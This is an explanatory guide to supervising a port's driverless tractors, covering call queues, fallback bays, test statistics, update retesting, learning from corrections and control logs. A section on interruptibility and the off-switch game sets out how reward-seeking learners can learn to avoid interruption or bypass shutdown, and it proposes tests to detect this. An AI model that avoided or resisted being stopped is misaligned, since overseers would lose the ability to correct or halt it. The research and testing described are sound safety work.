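Hiring enough people for the worst case is expensive. Eight operators could clear 40 simultaneous calls in 15 minutes, but on a normal day each would have 7.5 minutes of work an hour. They would also get little of the practice they need for emergencies.

A priority queue costs much less. Suppose 4 of the 40 stopped tractors are blocking the ambulance road. If operators take calls in random order, those four wait 13.5 minutes on average. Moving them to the front gets them answered at once and raises the average wait for the other 36 from 13.5 minutes to 15. The port should rank calls by what each tractor is obstructing, and move long-waiting calls up the list so that none waits forever. The ranking must also account for tractors that block each other. Bryant Walker Smith, writing for Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, pointed out that some of the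 San Francisco robotaxis were blocking other robotaxis, so clearing the streets could require freeing particular cars first.

With several tiers of operator, the port can keep its most experienced people for the hardest calls. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) describes one example, Waymo's US-based response team, which deals with collisions, police and towing. But separate groups can't cover for each other. If the port divides its four operators into two pairs and gives each pair half the calls, 10% of calls wait instead of 2%, and the mean delay rises from 1 second to 12. Senior operators should therefore take ordinary calls when they are free, but the emergency line needs someone who does nothing else during a surge.

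A second control room elsewhere protects the port if the first loses power, and can lend staff to the first. Futurism's *Here's How Many Remote Operators Waymo Has Per Self-Driving Taxi* quotes Waymo's letter to Markey, which describes its four centres as "geographically redundant". But distant operators help only if they know the yard and can still connect to the vehicles. The San Francisco power cut also knocked out mobile networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025).

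The port can also limit how many tractors are moving. With 20 running instead of 40, four operators could clear a surge of simultaneous calls in 15 minutes. The port might run half the fleet when fog is forecast, and automatically stop assigning new jobs once six calls are waiting. An automatic rule matters because whoever would otherwise decide is likely to be busy with the queue and may hope that conditions will soon improve.

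However many operators are on shift, the fallback must be safe for as long as a request may have to wait. A car stopped at a junction causes little trouble for a few seconds but can be a serious obstruction after 40 minutes. Interiano wrote that an Aurora truck whose request goes unanswered would make a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway. The tractors likewise park in a bay if nobody answers, but the port designed that rule with one tractor in mind. If 40 tractors need a bay and only 25 bays are free, 15 tractors will brake after 60 seconds, wherever they are. The port therefore needs at least 15 more marked stopping places, away from the crane lanes and the ambulance road. Each tractor should reserve a place before it sets off so that two don't head for the same one.

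## Testing override, and testing it again when the system learns

The port has many rules for its 40 driverless tractors, but nobody has yet watched a tractor lose its radio link in a crane lane, or an operator answer a call at the end of a long shift. To find out whether the rules work, the port has to cause failures on purpose and measure what the tractors and staff do.

### Five tests, from one button to the whole yard

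A missed escalation occurs when a tractor should have called for help but didn't. A false escalation is an unjustified call for help. A transfer fails if the operator doesn't accept control within the port's 67-second limit, or accepts it without correctly identifying the obstacle. The port should run the tests in the order below, because a full exercise provides little evidence if the stop buttons don't work. The figures are illustrative.

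| Test | What the port does | Measure | Pass condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop functions | Presses a stop button while a loaded tractor drives at 5 m/s on dry ground | Time to a safe state | At rest within 2.3 s and 6.5 m every time, and no movement when somebody resets the button |
| Injected faults | Freezes a camera, shifts a sensor's readings or blocks the brake signal, with fault-free runs mixed in | Missed and false escalations | No missed escalation in 149 faults, and no false one in 299 fault-free runs |
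| Lost links | Cuts the radio during automatic driving, remote driving and a handover | Time to a safe state | At rest within 2.5 s under remote driving and 65 s otherwise |
| Takeover drills | Makes a stopped tractor request a driver without warning the operator | Failed transfers | At most 13 in 100, each ending in fallback |
| Full exercise | Makes all 40 tractors call at once while somebody rings the emergency line | Time to a safe state, and time to answer | Ambulance road clear within 4 minutes, emergency line answered within 30 s, every tractor in a marked place |

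The port's fault trigger detects missing signals, so it may well fail the frozen-camera test the first time. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* suggests testing other faults, including wrong timestamps, slow processing, weak actuators and overheating. It also recommends grouping test cases by cause, since a hundred variations on one camera fault still cover only one cause.

Some faults matter only in combination. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), a proposed method for evaluating AI systems, treats two safeguards as possibly linked until somebody has tested them with both degraded. It also fixes the pass conditions before testing starts, because a team that sees two failures may otherwise decide afterward that two is acceptable.

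Operators should know that drills will happen, but not when, and the drills should include busy periods and some planted mistakes. For example, a stationary tractor with its motor disabled could send a picture of a dummy dressed as a crouching worker, labelled "tarpaulin". An operator who approves driving over it trusts the system too much, a problem that response times would not reveal. Srivastava gives human oversight credit only when somebody has measured it with planted errors at a realistic workload, and doesn't accept a team's measurements of itself when the consequences are serious. Nobody has yet tested whether R-BED improves decisions, but following these two rules would take the port little effort.

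The testers should also record whether each tractor acted safely. A count of deliveries alone would rank a tractor that delivered its container by driving through a closed lane above one that safely stopped and waited.

### How many clean trials the port needs

If a tractor missed 2% of faults, it would have a 4.9% chance (0.98¹⁴⁹) of getting through 149 trials without a miss. A clean series of 149 therefore lets the port claim at least 98% reliability with 95% confidence. In general, n clean trials support a failure rate no higher than 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n, at that confidence level. Srivastava gives 29 clean trials for 90% reliability, 299 for 99% and 2,995 for 99.9%.

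Even a tractor that is 99.5% reliable has only a 47% chance of getting through 149 trials without a failure. The port could instead allow one failure in 236 trials, which supports the same claim and which that tractor would pass 67% of the time, but it must choose between the two tests before it starts. If the port restarts the 149-trial test after every failure without repairing anything, a tractor that fails 2% of the time has about a 40% chance of passing within ten attempts.

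The trials also have to be independent. If the port presses one button 149 times on a dry afternoon, it learns only whether that button works in those conditions. It should spread the trials over different tractors, loads, weather and times of day.

A stop button that works 98% of the time is not nearly good enough, because the tractor would fail to stop on one press in fifty. Demonstrating 99.9% reliability by testing alone would take almost 3,000 stops without a failure. The port therefore needs a stop circuit with a design that engineers can analyse, preferably backed by a second, separate circuit. If two circuits each worked 98% of the time and failed independently, both would fail together only 0.04% of the time, but a flooded cabinet could disable both.

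### What 400 supervised hours can show

ARC, the governance proposal by Eide and Holt, makes robots earn their autonomy. Each grant of authority covers one robot, one class of task and one site. For conditional autonomy near people in an institution such as a care home, ARC proposes four conditions:

- at least 400 supervised hours;
- at most 0.25 interventions per 100 hours that are attributable to the robot's behaviour;
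- at least 98% compliance with the fallback ladder;
- no unresolved near miss or injury.

The second condition allows one intervention in 400 hours. If interventions occur independently and at a constant rate, a robot that needs 1.2 per 100 hours will still have one or none in 400 hours about 5% of the time. A single intervention is therefore compatible with a rate nearly five times ARC's limit. Even a robot with no interventions in that time could have a true rate of 0.75 per 100 hours.

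| True rate per 100 hours | Chance of passing ARC's intervention test |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | 94% |
| 0.25 | 74% |
| 0.50 | 41% |
| 1.00 | 9% |

The test keeps out most of the really bad robots. But showing with 95% confidence that a robot's rate is no higher than 0.25 interventions per 100 hours would take about 1,200 hours without an intervention, or 1,900 hours with one. The port's 40 tractors could accumulate 1,900 hours in two days if it pooled their records, but pooling assumes that the tractors are interchangeable, and it might not rain during those two days.

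The port must also decide what counts as an intervention. Its tractors together make 20 calls an hour, or 50 per 100 tractor-hours, which is 200 times ARC's limit. Counting those calls would favour a tractor that never asks for help. The port would do better to count overrides that no tractor requested and that reviewers later judged necessary, and to test escalation separately.

The fallback condition has a similar weakness because a robot may meet few exceptions in 400 hours. A robot that skips the ladder once in 50 exceptions has an observed compliance of exactly 98%, but its true compliance could be 91%. The port can get enough exceptions by injecting faults. Eide and Holt describe all these values as proposals that should be revised using deployment data, so 400 hours is not a proven safe amount.

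### Why people may intervene rarely

California has required companies testing self-driving cars to report "disengagements", in which the technology fails or the test driver has to take over for safety. For 2019, Baidu reported 6 in about 108,000 miles and Waymo reported 110 in about 1.45 million miles. That is one every 18,000 miles for Baidu and one every 13,000 for Waymo, so Baidu appeared to be ahead.

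Six events are too few to support that ranking. Baidu's record was compatible with one disengagement every 9,000 miles, by the same method as before. The companies also drove on different roads and decided for themselves which takeovers to report. A company can improve its figure by choosing quiet streets, or worsen it by deliberately testing in difficult places. In 2025 the state's Department of Motor Vehicles proposed replacing these counts with reports of specific events, such as system failures and immobilised vehicles.

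Inattention also lowers the number of overrides. Suppose one group of tractors makes 10 dangerous errors in a month and its operators catch 9. Another group makes 30, but its operators are tired and catch 6. The second group has fewer overrides, but its operators miss 24 dangerous errors, compared with 1 in the first group.

Planted errors can help distinguish between these explanations. If the second group's operators catch 10 of 50 planted errors, they are catching about 20%, so their 6 real overrides suggest about 30 real errors. This estimate works only if the planted errors are as easy to notice as the real ones. To account for easy conditions, the port should compare tractors on the same routes in the same weather.

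### What an update changes

Suppose the tractors pass every test on Monday and the port installs new driving software on Tuesday. The old software always stopped at spilled grain and called an operator. The new version drives round it correctly nine times in ten but otherwise drives towards the quay edge. An operator who has learned that tractors stop at grain won't be watching for this mistake. She might also see a correct detour, think something has gone wrong and stop the tractor.

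In 2019, Gagan Bansal and colleagues showed that an update that makes an AI adviser more accurate overall can reduce the performance of the team it forms with its user. Participants in their online task learned when to trust the adviser, and the update could introduce errors in new places.

Updates can also invalidate the port's uncertainty thresholds. Repeating every test after every change would be safe but slow, since 149 injected faults at five minutes a trial take more than 12 hours. The port should decide in advance which test results each change invalidates.

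| Change | Tests to repeat | Results that can usually stand |
|---|---|---|
| New or retrained driving software | Injected faults, uncertainty thresholds, takeover drills | Stop functions, if their circuits are separate |
| Replaced or recalibrated obstacle sensor | Injected faults, collision-braking distances | Lost links |
| New brakes or heavier loads | Stop functions, every switching boundary | Control-room response times |
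| New radio network | Lost links, takeover drills | Stop functions on the tractor |
| Redesigned console or new shift pattern | Takeover drills, full exercise | Stop functions, injected faults |
| Larger fleet or new yard area | Full exercise, fallback routes | Stop functions on the same surface |

Srivastava proposes a more systematic version in which each test result lists the components it depends on and how strongly. If a result depends critically on the driving model, a major change to the model invalidates the result, a minor change requires a retest, and a patch requires somebody to check that the result still holds. If a result lists no dependencies, anything larger than a patch requires a retest. The scheme doesn't account for small patches that add up to a large change, so the port needs its own limit, such as a full retest after every tenth patch.

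Test results are harder to keep current for robots that learn on the job. ARC lets a robot with frozen software, or with updates that somebody approves, reach "limited high autonomy". It caps a robot that learns on site one level lower, and one that learns from the whole fleet two levels lower unless each site controls its own updates. These limits are also untested, but the principle is sound, because earlier test results no longer support a robot that has since changed.

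### Robots that learn from corrections

Overrides are useful training data because they show a robot what to do in situations it handles badly. A robot that only copies human demonstrations tends to drift into positions that nobody demonstrated, where its errors compound. In 2018 Michael Kelly and colleagues proposed HG-DAgger, short for "human-gated dataset aggregation", to address this problem. The learner drives a car until a person thinks it is getting into trouble. The person then takes over until the car is safe again, and the learner trains on those corrections. In simulation and in a real car, this produced better driving than ordinary imitation.

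HG-DAgger also used the interventions to set a warning threshold. It measured how much several copies of the trained network disagreed each time the person took over, and averaged the most recent quarter of those measurements. The method depends on an attentive supervisor, because if the person habitually takes over late, the warnings will come late too.

Newer systems combine corrections with reinforcement learning, in which a robot tries actions and learns which ones earn a reward. Jianlan Luo and colleagues published one called HIL-SERL in *Science Robotics* in 2025. People used a hand controller to correct robot arms while the arms practised tasks such as fitting a memory card into a circuit board. After 1 to 2.5 hours of training on most tasks, the arms succeeded almost every time. On average, they succeeded twice as often as arms trained by imitation and worked 1.8 times as fast.

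In November 2025 the company Physical Intelligence reported a similar approach with a large general-purpose robot model, π*0.6. The robot learned from demonstrations, remote corrections and its own attempts at jobs such as making espresso and folding laundry. On some of the hardest tasks, this training more than doubled the work done per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. The 2026 system by Liu and colleagues stores corrections in memory instead of retraining.

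These results are strong, but they mostly measure whether the robot completes its task. They don't show that it still calls for help when it should.

Human corrections can also be wrong, but the training method for π*0.6 marks every one as a good action. A robot trained this way on the novices' waypoints from Jiang and colleagues' tunnel experiment would have learned to enter the passage that was causing the trouble. The port should have an experienced operator review corrections before the tractors train on them.

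Luo and colleagues warned against long interventions that carry the robot all the way to success, because the learner then overestimates how well it was doing beforehand. In *Hierarchical Planning and Policy Shaping Shared Autonomy for Articulated Robots* (2023), when a simulated human overrode the learner's action 80% of the time, training became much harder and produced a worse policy. The paper attributes this to a mismatch between the designed reward and what a human might care about.

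### When a robot learns to avoid interruption

A reward-seeking robot may also learn from the interruption itself. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that can sort boxes indoors for a reward of 0.6 or carry boxes in from outside for a reward of 1. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person shuts the robot down and carries it inside, so it earns nothing. Ignoring the time spent going outside, an outdoor job is worth 0.5 on average, so the robot learns to stay indoors even though its owner wants the outdoor boxes more.

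At the port, a tractor might learn to take a long detour because ground staff keep pausing it on the direct road. It can learn this just by treating pauses as a feature of the road, without any wish to survive.

Orseau and Armstrong call a learner "safely interruptible" if, despite past interruptions, it ends up choosing what would be best if nobody ever interrupted it again. They found that this depends on a small detail of the learning method. Two standard methods, Q-learning and Sarsa, keep a table of values Q(s, a), which estimate the future reward from taking action a in situation s. After each step they move the old value towards a target:

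- Q-learning: r + γ max Q(s′, a′)
- Sarsa: r + γ Q(s′, a′), where a′ is the action that actually came next

Here r is the immediate reward, s′ is the new situation, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Q-learning uses the value of the best next action, even if the robot did something else.

Suppose a tractor enters the direct road, where continuing is worth 10 and stopping is worth 0. Staff stop it half the time, the immediate reward r is 0 and the discount factor γ is 0.9. Q-learning values entering the road at 0.9 × 10 = 9. Sarsa includes the forced stops, so its value averages 0.9 × 5 = 4.5. If the detour is worth 6, the Q-learning tractor takes the direct road and the Sarsa tractor takes the detour.

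In the repaired version of Sarsa, the learner updates its table after an interruption with an action drawn from its own policy instead of the one the human forced on it. Orseau and Armstrong proved that this version, "Safe Sarsa", is safely interruptible.

#### What the proof assumes

The proof requires the robot to keep trying every action in every situation. If people always stop it at the same place, it never learns what happens past that point. Orseau and Armstrong therefore let the robot ignore the stop button some of the time, with a probability that shrinks towards zero. Under one schedule that satisfies their proof, the robot would ignore 14% of presses after 1,000 steps and still ignore 7% after a million. A port could not accept that on a real tractor, but it could use such a schedule in simulation and keep the physical button working every time.

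The proof also assumes a correct reward, a limited number of situations and unlimited time to learn. Modern robots use large neural networks, which the result for Q-learning and Sarsa doesn't cover. Orseau and Armstrong extended a weaker form of the result to an idealised learner that no real computer could run, but they left open whether methods that adjust a policy directly could be safely interruptible. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) turned the problem into a small test in which a simulated agent can disable its interruptions by stepping on a button, which a safely interruptible agent has no reason to do.

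Later work suggests that the choice of learning method is just as important. In *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, Langlois and Everitt (2021) analysed what happens when the action carried out differs from the one the learner chose. Some common methods ignored the changes completely, while others learned, to varying degrees, to avoid changes that reduced their reward. In a fleet, stopping one machine can also alter what the others learn, so *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) extends the definition of safe interruptibility to several learners.

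### The off-switch game

Safe interruptibility makes a robot disregard interruptions when it learns. Another approach is to give the robot an incentive to allow them. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot that is trying to do what a human wants but is unsure what that is. The robot can act at once, bypassing the human, or switch itself off, which has a utility of 0. It can also announce its plan and let the human decide whether to switch it off.

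Suppose a tractor could take a shortcut that has an 80% chance of benefiting the port by 10 units and a 20% chance of harming it by 30.

- Acting at once is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2 on average.
- Switching off is worth 0.
- Letting a perfectly rational human decide is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8, because the human stops every bad shortcut.

So the tractor does better by not disabling its off switch, because the human's decision gives it information it lacks. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that this holds whenever the human is rational and the robot is unsure whether its plan is good or bad.

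If the human decides wrongly with probability e, however, deferring is worth 8 − 14e, which is better than acting at once only if e is below 43%. Now suppose the tractor is 99% sure that the shortcut is good. Acting is worth 9.6 and deferring is worth 9.9 − 10.2e, so the tractor should bypass anyone who errs more than about 3% of the time. The port uses the same comparison to decide when a question is worth asking, but here the tractor uses it to decide whether to let a person stop it.

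For a robot whose belief about the plan's value follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the general condition for deferring is

σ² E[π′] > |μ| P(C)

P(C) is the chance that the human overrules the robot's best guess. E[π′] measures how much more likely the human is to allow a plan as its value increases, so it is high for a person with good judgement. The robot defers if it is uncertain enough and the human's judgement is good enough. For example, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues wrote that a car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch.

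Designers can't simply make a robot as uncertain as possible. In the paper's simulations, too much uncertainty made the robot less useful, especially when it had more actions to choose from.

#### Objections

In the game, the robot has only one way to learn what the human wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged that a robot with other sources of information might disable the switch, consult those sources and then decide for itself. The game also assumes that the robot pursues the human's interests from the start, which is much of what a worried operator would want to establish.

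*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops the assumption that the human knows everything the robot knows. The robot may then do best by avoiding shutdown, even if the human is perfectly rational. For example, an operator who sees only a clear lane might tell a tractor to stop over a fire that the tractor has detected. Garber and colleagues also found that adding a limited communication channel can even make the robot defer less.

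Asking the human may also have drawbacks. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), a robot that already has full information about the human's preferences gains nothing by deferring to a rational human, so any drawback to asking makes deferring worse than choosing the better option itself.

These objections all come from letting the robot weigh a shutdown against its other goals. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) instead treats the shutdown command as an emergency stop whose value doesn't depend on the task. The robot should neither block the command nor cause it, and should otherwise work normally. "Non-Archimedean" refers to preferences in which no amount of one good can make up for losing another, so no number of delivered containers would justify ignoring the command. This is closer to what the port needs,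 although writing down such a preference doesn't ensure that a trained network will have it.

The port doesn't have to settle this argument to protect its stop buttons, which should cut the power through a circuit that the driving software can't alter. But a circuit can't prevent a tractor from learning to stay away from the people who carry the buttons, so the port should test for that after each round of training. It can run the old and new software in simulation on the same jobs, with nobody interrupting. If the old software takes the direct road on 60% of trips and the new software takes it on 35%, although the road is still just as fast, the port should suspect that the tractors have learned to avoid interruptions and keep the update off the real ones until engineers have found the cause.

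## Recording who was in control

Suppose tractor 17 scrapes a parked van while driving around spilled grain. The operator remembers the tractor driving itself, but the manufacturer insists that she had taken over. A control record, which is a time-stamped log of who held control, what was requested and what each party did, should settle the dispute, but only if the port decided before the accident what the log would record.

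### Starting from the investigator's questions

| Question | What the log needs |
|---|---|
| Who held control? | The tractor's state, the person or software in control, and every change of either |
| What did the tractor detect? | The objects its software identified, and the raw images |
| Which trigger fired? | The trigger, the measured value and the threshold in use at the time |
| What did the operator see? | The picture as it appeared on her screen, its age, and any alarm |
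| What did each party request, and what was the answer? | A request number, the recipient, and whether the request was accepted, refused or left to expire |
| What happened next? | The commands, and separately the measured speed, steering and braking |
| Which version was running? | The versions of the driving software, map, calibration and console |

The raw images matter because the software's list of objects omits anything the software missed. Commands and measured movement need separate entries because a "brake" command without a loss of speed suggests a brake fault.

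Ignored requests are easy to leave out of the log, because a person who does nothing creates no event. The tractor must therefore write an entry when a request's time limit expires. The console must also confirm that it displayed the request, or nobody can tell whether the operator ignored it or never received it.

Recording the software version lets engineers replay the incident by running the same software on the stored sensor data. This is often the only practical way to investigate a neural network, because engineers can't tell from a log of its decisions why it made them.

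### A sample record

This illustrative record covers the grain incident. Its header identifies tractor 17, driving software 6.2.1, map 114, calibration 31 and console software 3.4.

| Entry | Time | In control | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 501 | 14:05:08.0 | Driving software | No lane markings for 0.5 s (limit 0.5 s); brakes |
| 502 | 14:05:10.3 | Driving software | At rest |
| 503 | 14:05:10.5 | Driving software | Sends takeover request 8841 to operator 6, with a picture |
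| 504 | 14:05:10.7 | Driving software | Console displays the request and live video 0.2 s old |
| 505 | 14:05:19.8 | Driving software | Operator 6 marks the obstacle as "loose grain" |
| 506 | 14:05:22.1 | Driving software | Operator 6 presses "accept"; tractor refuses because the joystick isn't in neutral |
| 507 | 14:05:24.5 | Operator 6 | Presses "accept" again; tractor confirms |
| 508 | 14:05:42.4 | Operator 6 | At rest after 30 m, top speed 2 m/s |
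| 509 | 14:05:44.0 | Operator 6 | Tractor finds the markings, passes its self-check and offers to resume |
| 510 | 14:05:49.2 | Driving software | Operator 6 presses "return"; tractor confirms |

If the tractor scraped the van at 14:05:31, the operator was driving. Entry 506 shows that she had tried to accept control earlier and the tractor had rejected the attempt. Without that entry, she would seem to have waited 14 seconds before responding.

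### Why a crash recorder isn't enough

Most new cars already have an event data recorder, which stores how the vehicle moved around the time of a crash. *Event Data Recorders*, a rule from the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, extends the stored period before a crash from 5 seconds to 20 and raises the sampling rate from 2 readings a second to 10, so each measurement has about 200 readings instead of 10. The extra readings help an investigator reconstruct the braking, but they don't establish whether a person or a computer was braking.

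A data storage system for automated driving (DSSAD) records whether the automated system or the driver was in control. Doherty (2021), in *IWG on EDRs/DSSAD*, wrote that the UN working group wanted a record that can help establish the cause of a crash and identify the status of both the system and the driver. This can decide who is liable. TRL, a British transport research organisation, gives the example of a record confirming that the automated system was driving. In Great Britain, liability would then fall on the company authorised to put the system on the road, not on the person in the driving seat.

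Crash recorders also need an impact large enough for the vehicle to detect. *UN Regulation No 160* (2021), from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), covers recorders in cars. One of the usual triggers is a change in speed of 8 km/h within 0.15 seconds. If a 30-tonne tractor moving at 5 m/s hits an 80-kilogram person, it slows by only about 5 × 80 ÷ 30,080 = 0.013 m/s, or 0.05 km/h, so a recorder with only that trigger would store nothing.

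Heavy vehicles have other triggers, but OICA and CLEPA's *Time-series data-recording triggers for heavy vehicles* (2026) argues that several are unreliable signs of a crash. "Sudden deceleration", for example, would fire too often for a vehicle that has to keep the data for several months. OICA and CLEPA represent vehicle makers and their suppliers, who have an interest in storing less, but the objection is reasonable. The two groups prefer triggers such as a collision detected by the automated system, but the software may miss a collision or misclassify it. The port should also save data whenever someone presses a stop button or takes control, even if nothing seems to have been hit.

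### What the UN regulations require

UN Regulation 157, the motorway regulation discussed earlier, requires a Data Storage System for Automated Driving (DSSAD). The 2026 regulation on automated driving, which is not yet in force, would require more data around an incident.

| | Regulation 157 | 2026 regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Events | Activation; deactivation and how the driver did it; transition demands and their reasons; suppressed driver input; emergency and minimum risk manoeuvres; detected collisions; severe failures | Activation, deactivation, leaving the operating domain and fallback, among others |
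| Data around a trigger | None; a crash recorder stores the motion separately | Vehicle motion and sensor information, with images in the April 2026 draft |
| Time | Date and time to the second, accurate to within 1 second | A time stamp for each event |
| Retention | Set by national law; a footnote recommends room for 2,500 entries, or about six months of use | Several months, according to the industry paper |

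The entries for the 2026 regulation's events and sensor data follow UNECE's *DSSAD guidance document*. Regulation 157 also requires each entry to identify the software version. When the memory is full, the recorder overwrites the oldest entries. Its data must survive a crash as severe as those in the UN's standard impact tests and remain readable even if the car has lost power.

A correction dated 16 April 2026, described in UNECE's *ADS* (2026), made images mandatory from 7 seconds before a trigger to 7 seconds after it. UNECE's *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026) lists further changes made to the data-recording specifications before the June vote but does not describe them. The image requirement may well remain, but a manufacturer should confirm this in the adopted text before building a recorder around it.

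Even if it did, 14 seconds of images would not be enough for the port. If the collision happened at 14:05:31, the first image would date from 14:05:24, after the operator had studied the picture and the tractor had rejected her first attempt to accept. The port should store what she saw from the moment of the request.

The recommended 2,500 entries would also fill up quickly. A tractor that works around the clock, calls every two hours and records ten entries a call would fill the memory in about 21 days. Storage is cheap, though. One minute of video for each of the fleet's 480 daily calls, at 5 megabits a second, takes up 18 gigabytes a day, or about 3.3 terabytes in six months.

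A fire may also destroy the recorder along with the vehicle. UNECE's *Event Data Recorders/Data Storage Systems for Automated Driving* (2026), the notes of a February meeting, shows that the working group had agreed on wording for power and communication failures but had not resolved whether to require fire-resistant storage. The tractors can send a copy of each entry to the control room and keep their own copy in case the link fails.

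Regulation 157 requires the recorder to signal to the driving system that it is working. The port could go further and refuse to let a tractor drive itself without a working recorder. Bilal and colleagues propose a similar scheme for software agents that run computer networks, with separate audit requirements for each level of autonomy.

### What EU and German law add

The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help identify risky situations and substantial changes to the system, and support monitoring after sale. Providers and the organisations using the systems must each keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. These duties will apply from the postponed dates given earlier. The Act lists which events to log only for remote biometric identification, so a port could satisfy its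 general wording with a log that omits refused requests.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which covers type approval of fully automated vehicles, is closer to what the port needs. Its list of events includes requests to a remote operator and the operator's replies, which Regulation 157 did not need to cover because the driver is in the car.

Germany's Road Traffic Act requires the keeper of a driverless vehicle to store data about remote supervision, including commands sent from outside the vehicle and the network's delay and bandwidth. The vehicle stores this data when the technical supervisor intervenes, after accidents and near misses, and when something disrupts normal operation. Network delay is worth recording in other systems too, because an operator who seems to have reacted late may have been watching delayed video.

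### The ethical black box

In *The Case for an Ethical Black Box* (2017), Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed a recorder for robots in general, modelled on the aircraft flight recorder. It would continuously store a robot's sensor readings and relevant internal states, so that investigators could find out why the robot had caused harm as well as how it had moved. They argued that without such a record, nobody could properly hold the people responsible for the robot to account.

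In 2022 Winfield, Jirotka and colleagues published a draft open standard for logging sensor data, actuator data and control decisions in social robots, such as home companion robots. Their RoboTIPS project also developed mock accidents, with volunteers playing the injured person, the witnesses and the investigators. These exercises can show that a log lacks information investigators need. They are weaker evidence about real accidents, because the robot's owner may have reasons to withhold the log.

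Continuous recording suits the port better than a home. A companion robot's camera would capture visitors, medicines and private conversations, so the robot might keep only a few minutes of images unless something goes wrong. The port can record for longer, but it needs rules for handling images of people.

### When two clocks disagree

The tractor and the control room each keep a log, and an investigator has to merge them. Suppose a stopped tractor alerts an operator at 10:00:05.0 and she takes over 1.5 seconds later. If the control room's clock is 2 seconds slow, its log puts the takeover at 10:00:04.5, half a second before the alert, so her response looks like an override that nobody asked for. If the clock is 2 seconds fast, she seems to have taken 3.5 seconds to respond.

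Equipment that meets the rules can produce an error of this size. Regulation 157 allows an error of 1 second either way, so two compliant recorders could differ by 2 seconds. Within a single recorder, the regulation avoids the problem by requiring the record to show the order of entries with the same time stamp.

Computers can measure the difference between two clocks by exchanging messages:

1. The tractor sends a message at 5.00 seconds by its own clock.
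2. The control room receives it at 3.10 by its clock.
3. The control room replies at 3.12.
4. The tractor receives the reply at 5.22.

The estimated offset is the average of the two apparent differences, [(3.10 − 5.00) + (3.12 − 5.22)] ÷ 2 = −2.00 seconds, so the control room's clock is 2 seconds slow. The messages spent a total of 0.20 seconds in transit. This method assumes that they took equally long in each direction. If one direction took nearly all of the 0.20 seconds, the estimate could be wrong by up to 0.10 seconds.

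The port should repeat this measurement every minute and log the result. It should correct the clocks gradually, because a clock that jumps back 2 seconds can scramble the order of entries even within one log. Numbering the entries, as in the sample record, gives a second check.

Request numbers also help establish the order of events. An acceptance that includes the number of request 8841 must have come after that request, whatever the clocks show. But if an operator presses "stop" at about the moment the tractor brakes by itself, neither record refers to the other, so only accurate clocks can establish which came first.

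### Exposing changes to the log

An operator, a port or a manufacturer might want to change a record after an accident. Hash chaining makes such changes detectable. A hash function turns any piece of data into a short code, and changing even one character produces a different code. With a good function, such as SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to find different data with the same code.

A recorder builds the chain like this:

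1. It writes entry 501 and calculates its code.
2. It joins that code to entry 502 and calculates a code for the two together.
3. It joins the new code to entry 503, and so on.
4. Every minute, it sends the latest code to somebody outside the port, such as an insurer.
5. After an accident, an investigator recalculates the chain and compares the result with the insurer's copy.

A simplified example shows why changing one entry changes every code after it. Each code is 7 times the previous code plus the new entry, starting from zero. Entries of 14, 30 and 52 give the codes 14, 128 and 948. If somebody changes the 30 to 20, the codes become 14, 118 and 878, and the last one no longer matches. Anyone could hide the change in this example by also adjusting the final entry, but a real hash function prevents that.

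Without the outside copy, a person with full access could change entry 503, recalculate every later code and produce a consistent chain. Even with the copy, someone could delete the entries written since the last code was sent, which could cover up to a minute.

Hash chaining can't show that an entry was true when the recorder wrote it. If a faulty sensor reports that the joystick was in neutral, the chain protects the false reading as well as it would a correct one. Hash chaining also can't reveal an event that nobody programmed the recorder to log. If operators can mute an alarm without creating an entry, the chain will still verify, even though the log has no record of the muting.

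The console should keep a second log with its own chain. Every message should then appear in both logs, which can catch some of these problems. If the tractor recorded sending request 8841 but the console did not record receiving it, investigators can examine the link and the console software. The tractor should also write an "alive" entry every second, so that a gap in the entries shows when the recorder stopped.

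### Systems that switch off before impact

An accurate record can still mislead if investigators look only at the moment of impact. In 2022 NHTSA reported on 16 crashes in which Teslas using the Autopilot driver-assistance system hit emergency or road-maintenance vehicles. On average, Autopilot had stopped controlling the car less than one second before the first impact.

If Autopilot switches off one second before a crash, a log of the state at impact would list the driver as in control, although one second is well below the 2.72-second average takeover time that Zhang and colleagues found. The software may disengage late because it detected the obstacle late, so the timing doesn't prove that Tesla designed Autopilot to switch off to avoid blame.

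NHTSA's crash-reporting order deals with this by covering a longer period before the crash. A company must report a crash if its system was in use at any time in the 30 seconds before it and the crash meets the order's other conditions. At 110 km/h, a car covers more than 900 metres in that time. Tesla has used a 5-second window for its own published safety figures. In 2026, NHTSA sought approval to renew the reporting requirements for three years, with less paperwork.

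A 30-second window also includes crashes that the system had nothing to do with, such as one where the driver deliberately took over 25 seconds earlier and then ran a red light. That is acceptable for deciding which crashes to report, but the window can't be used to determine who caused them. The port should use the same window whether control passes to the operator or back to the tractor, since an operator who returns control 3 seconds before the tractor hits something may have left it unable to avoid the collision.

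### What Cruise left out

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi braked, hit her and stopped. Its software had misclassified the collision as a side impact, so it tried to pull over, a fallback meant to make the situation safer. In doing so, it dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7 mph and injured her further.

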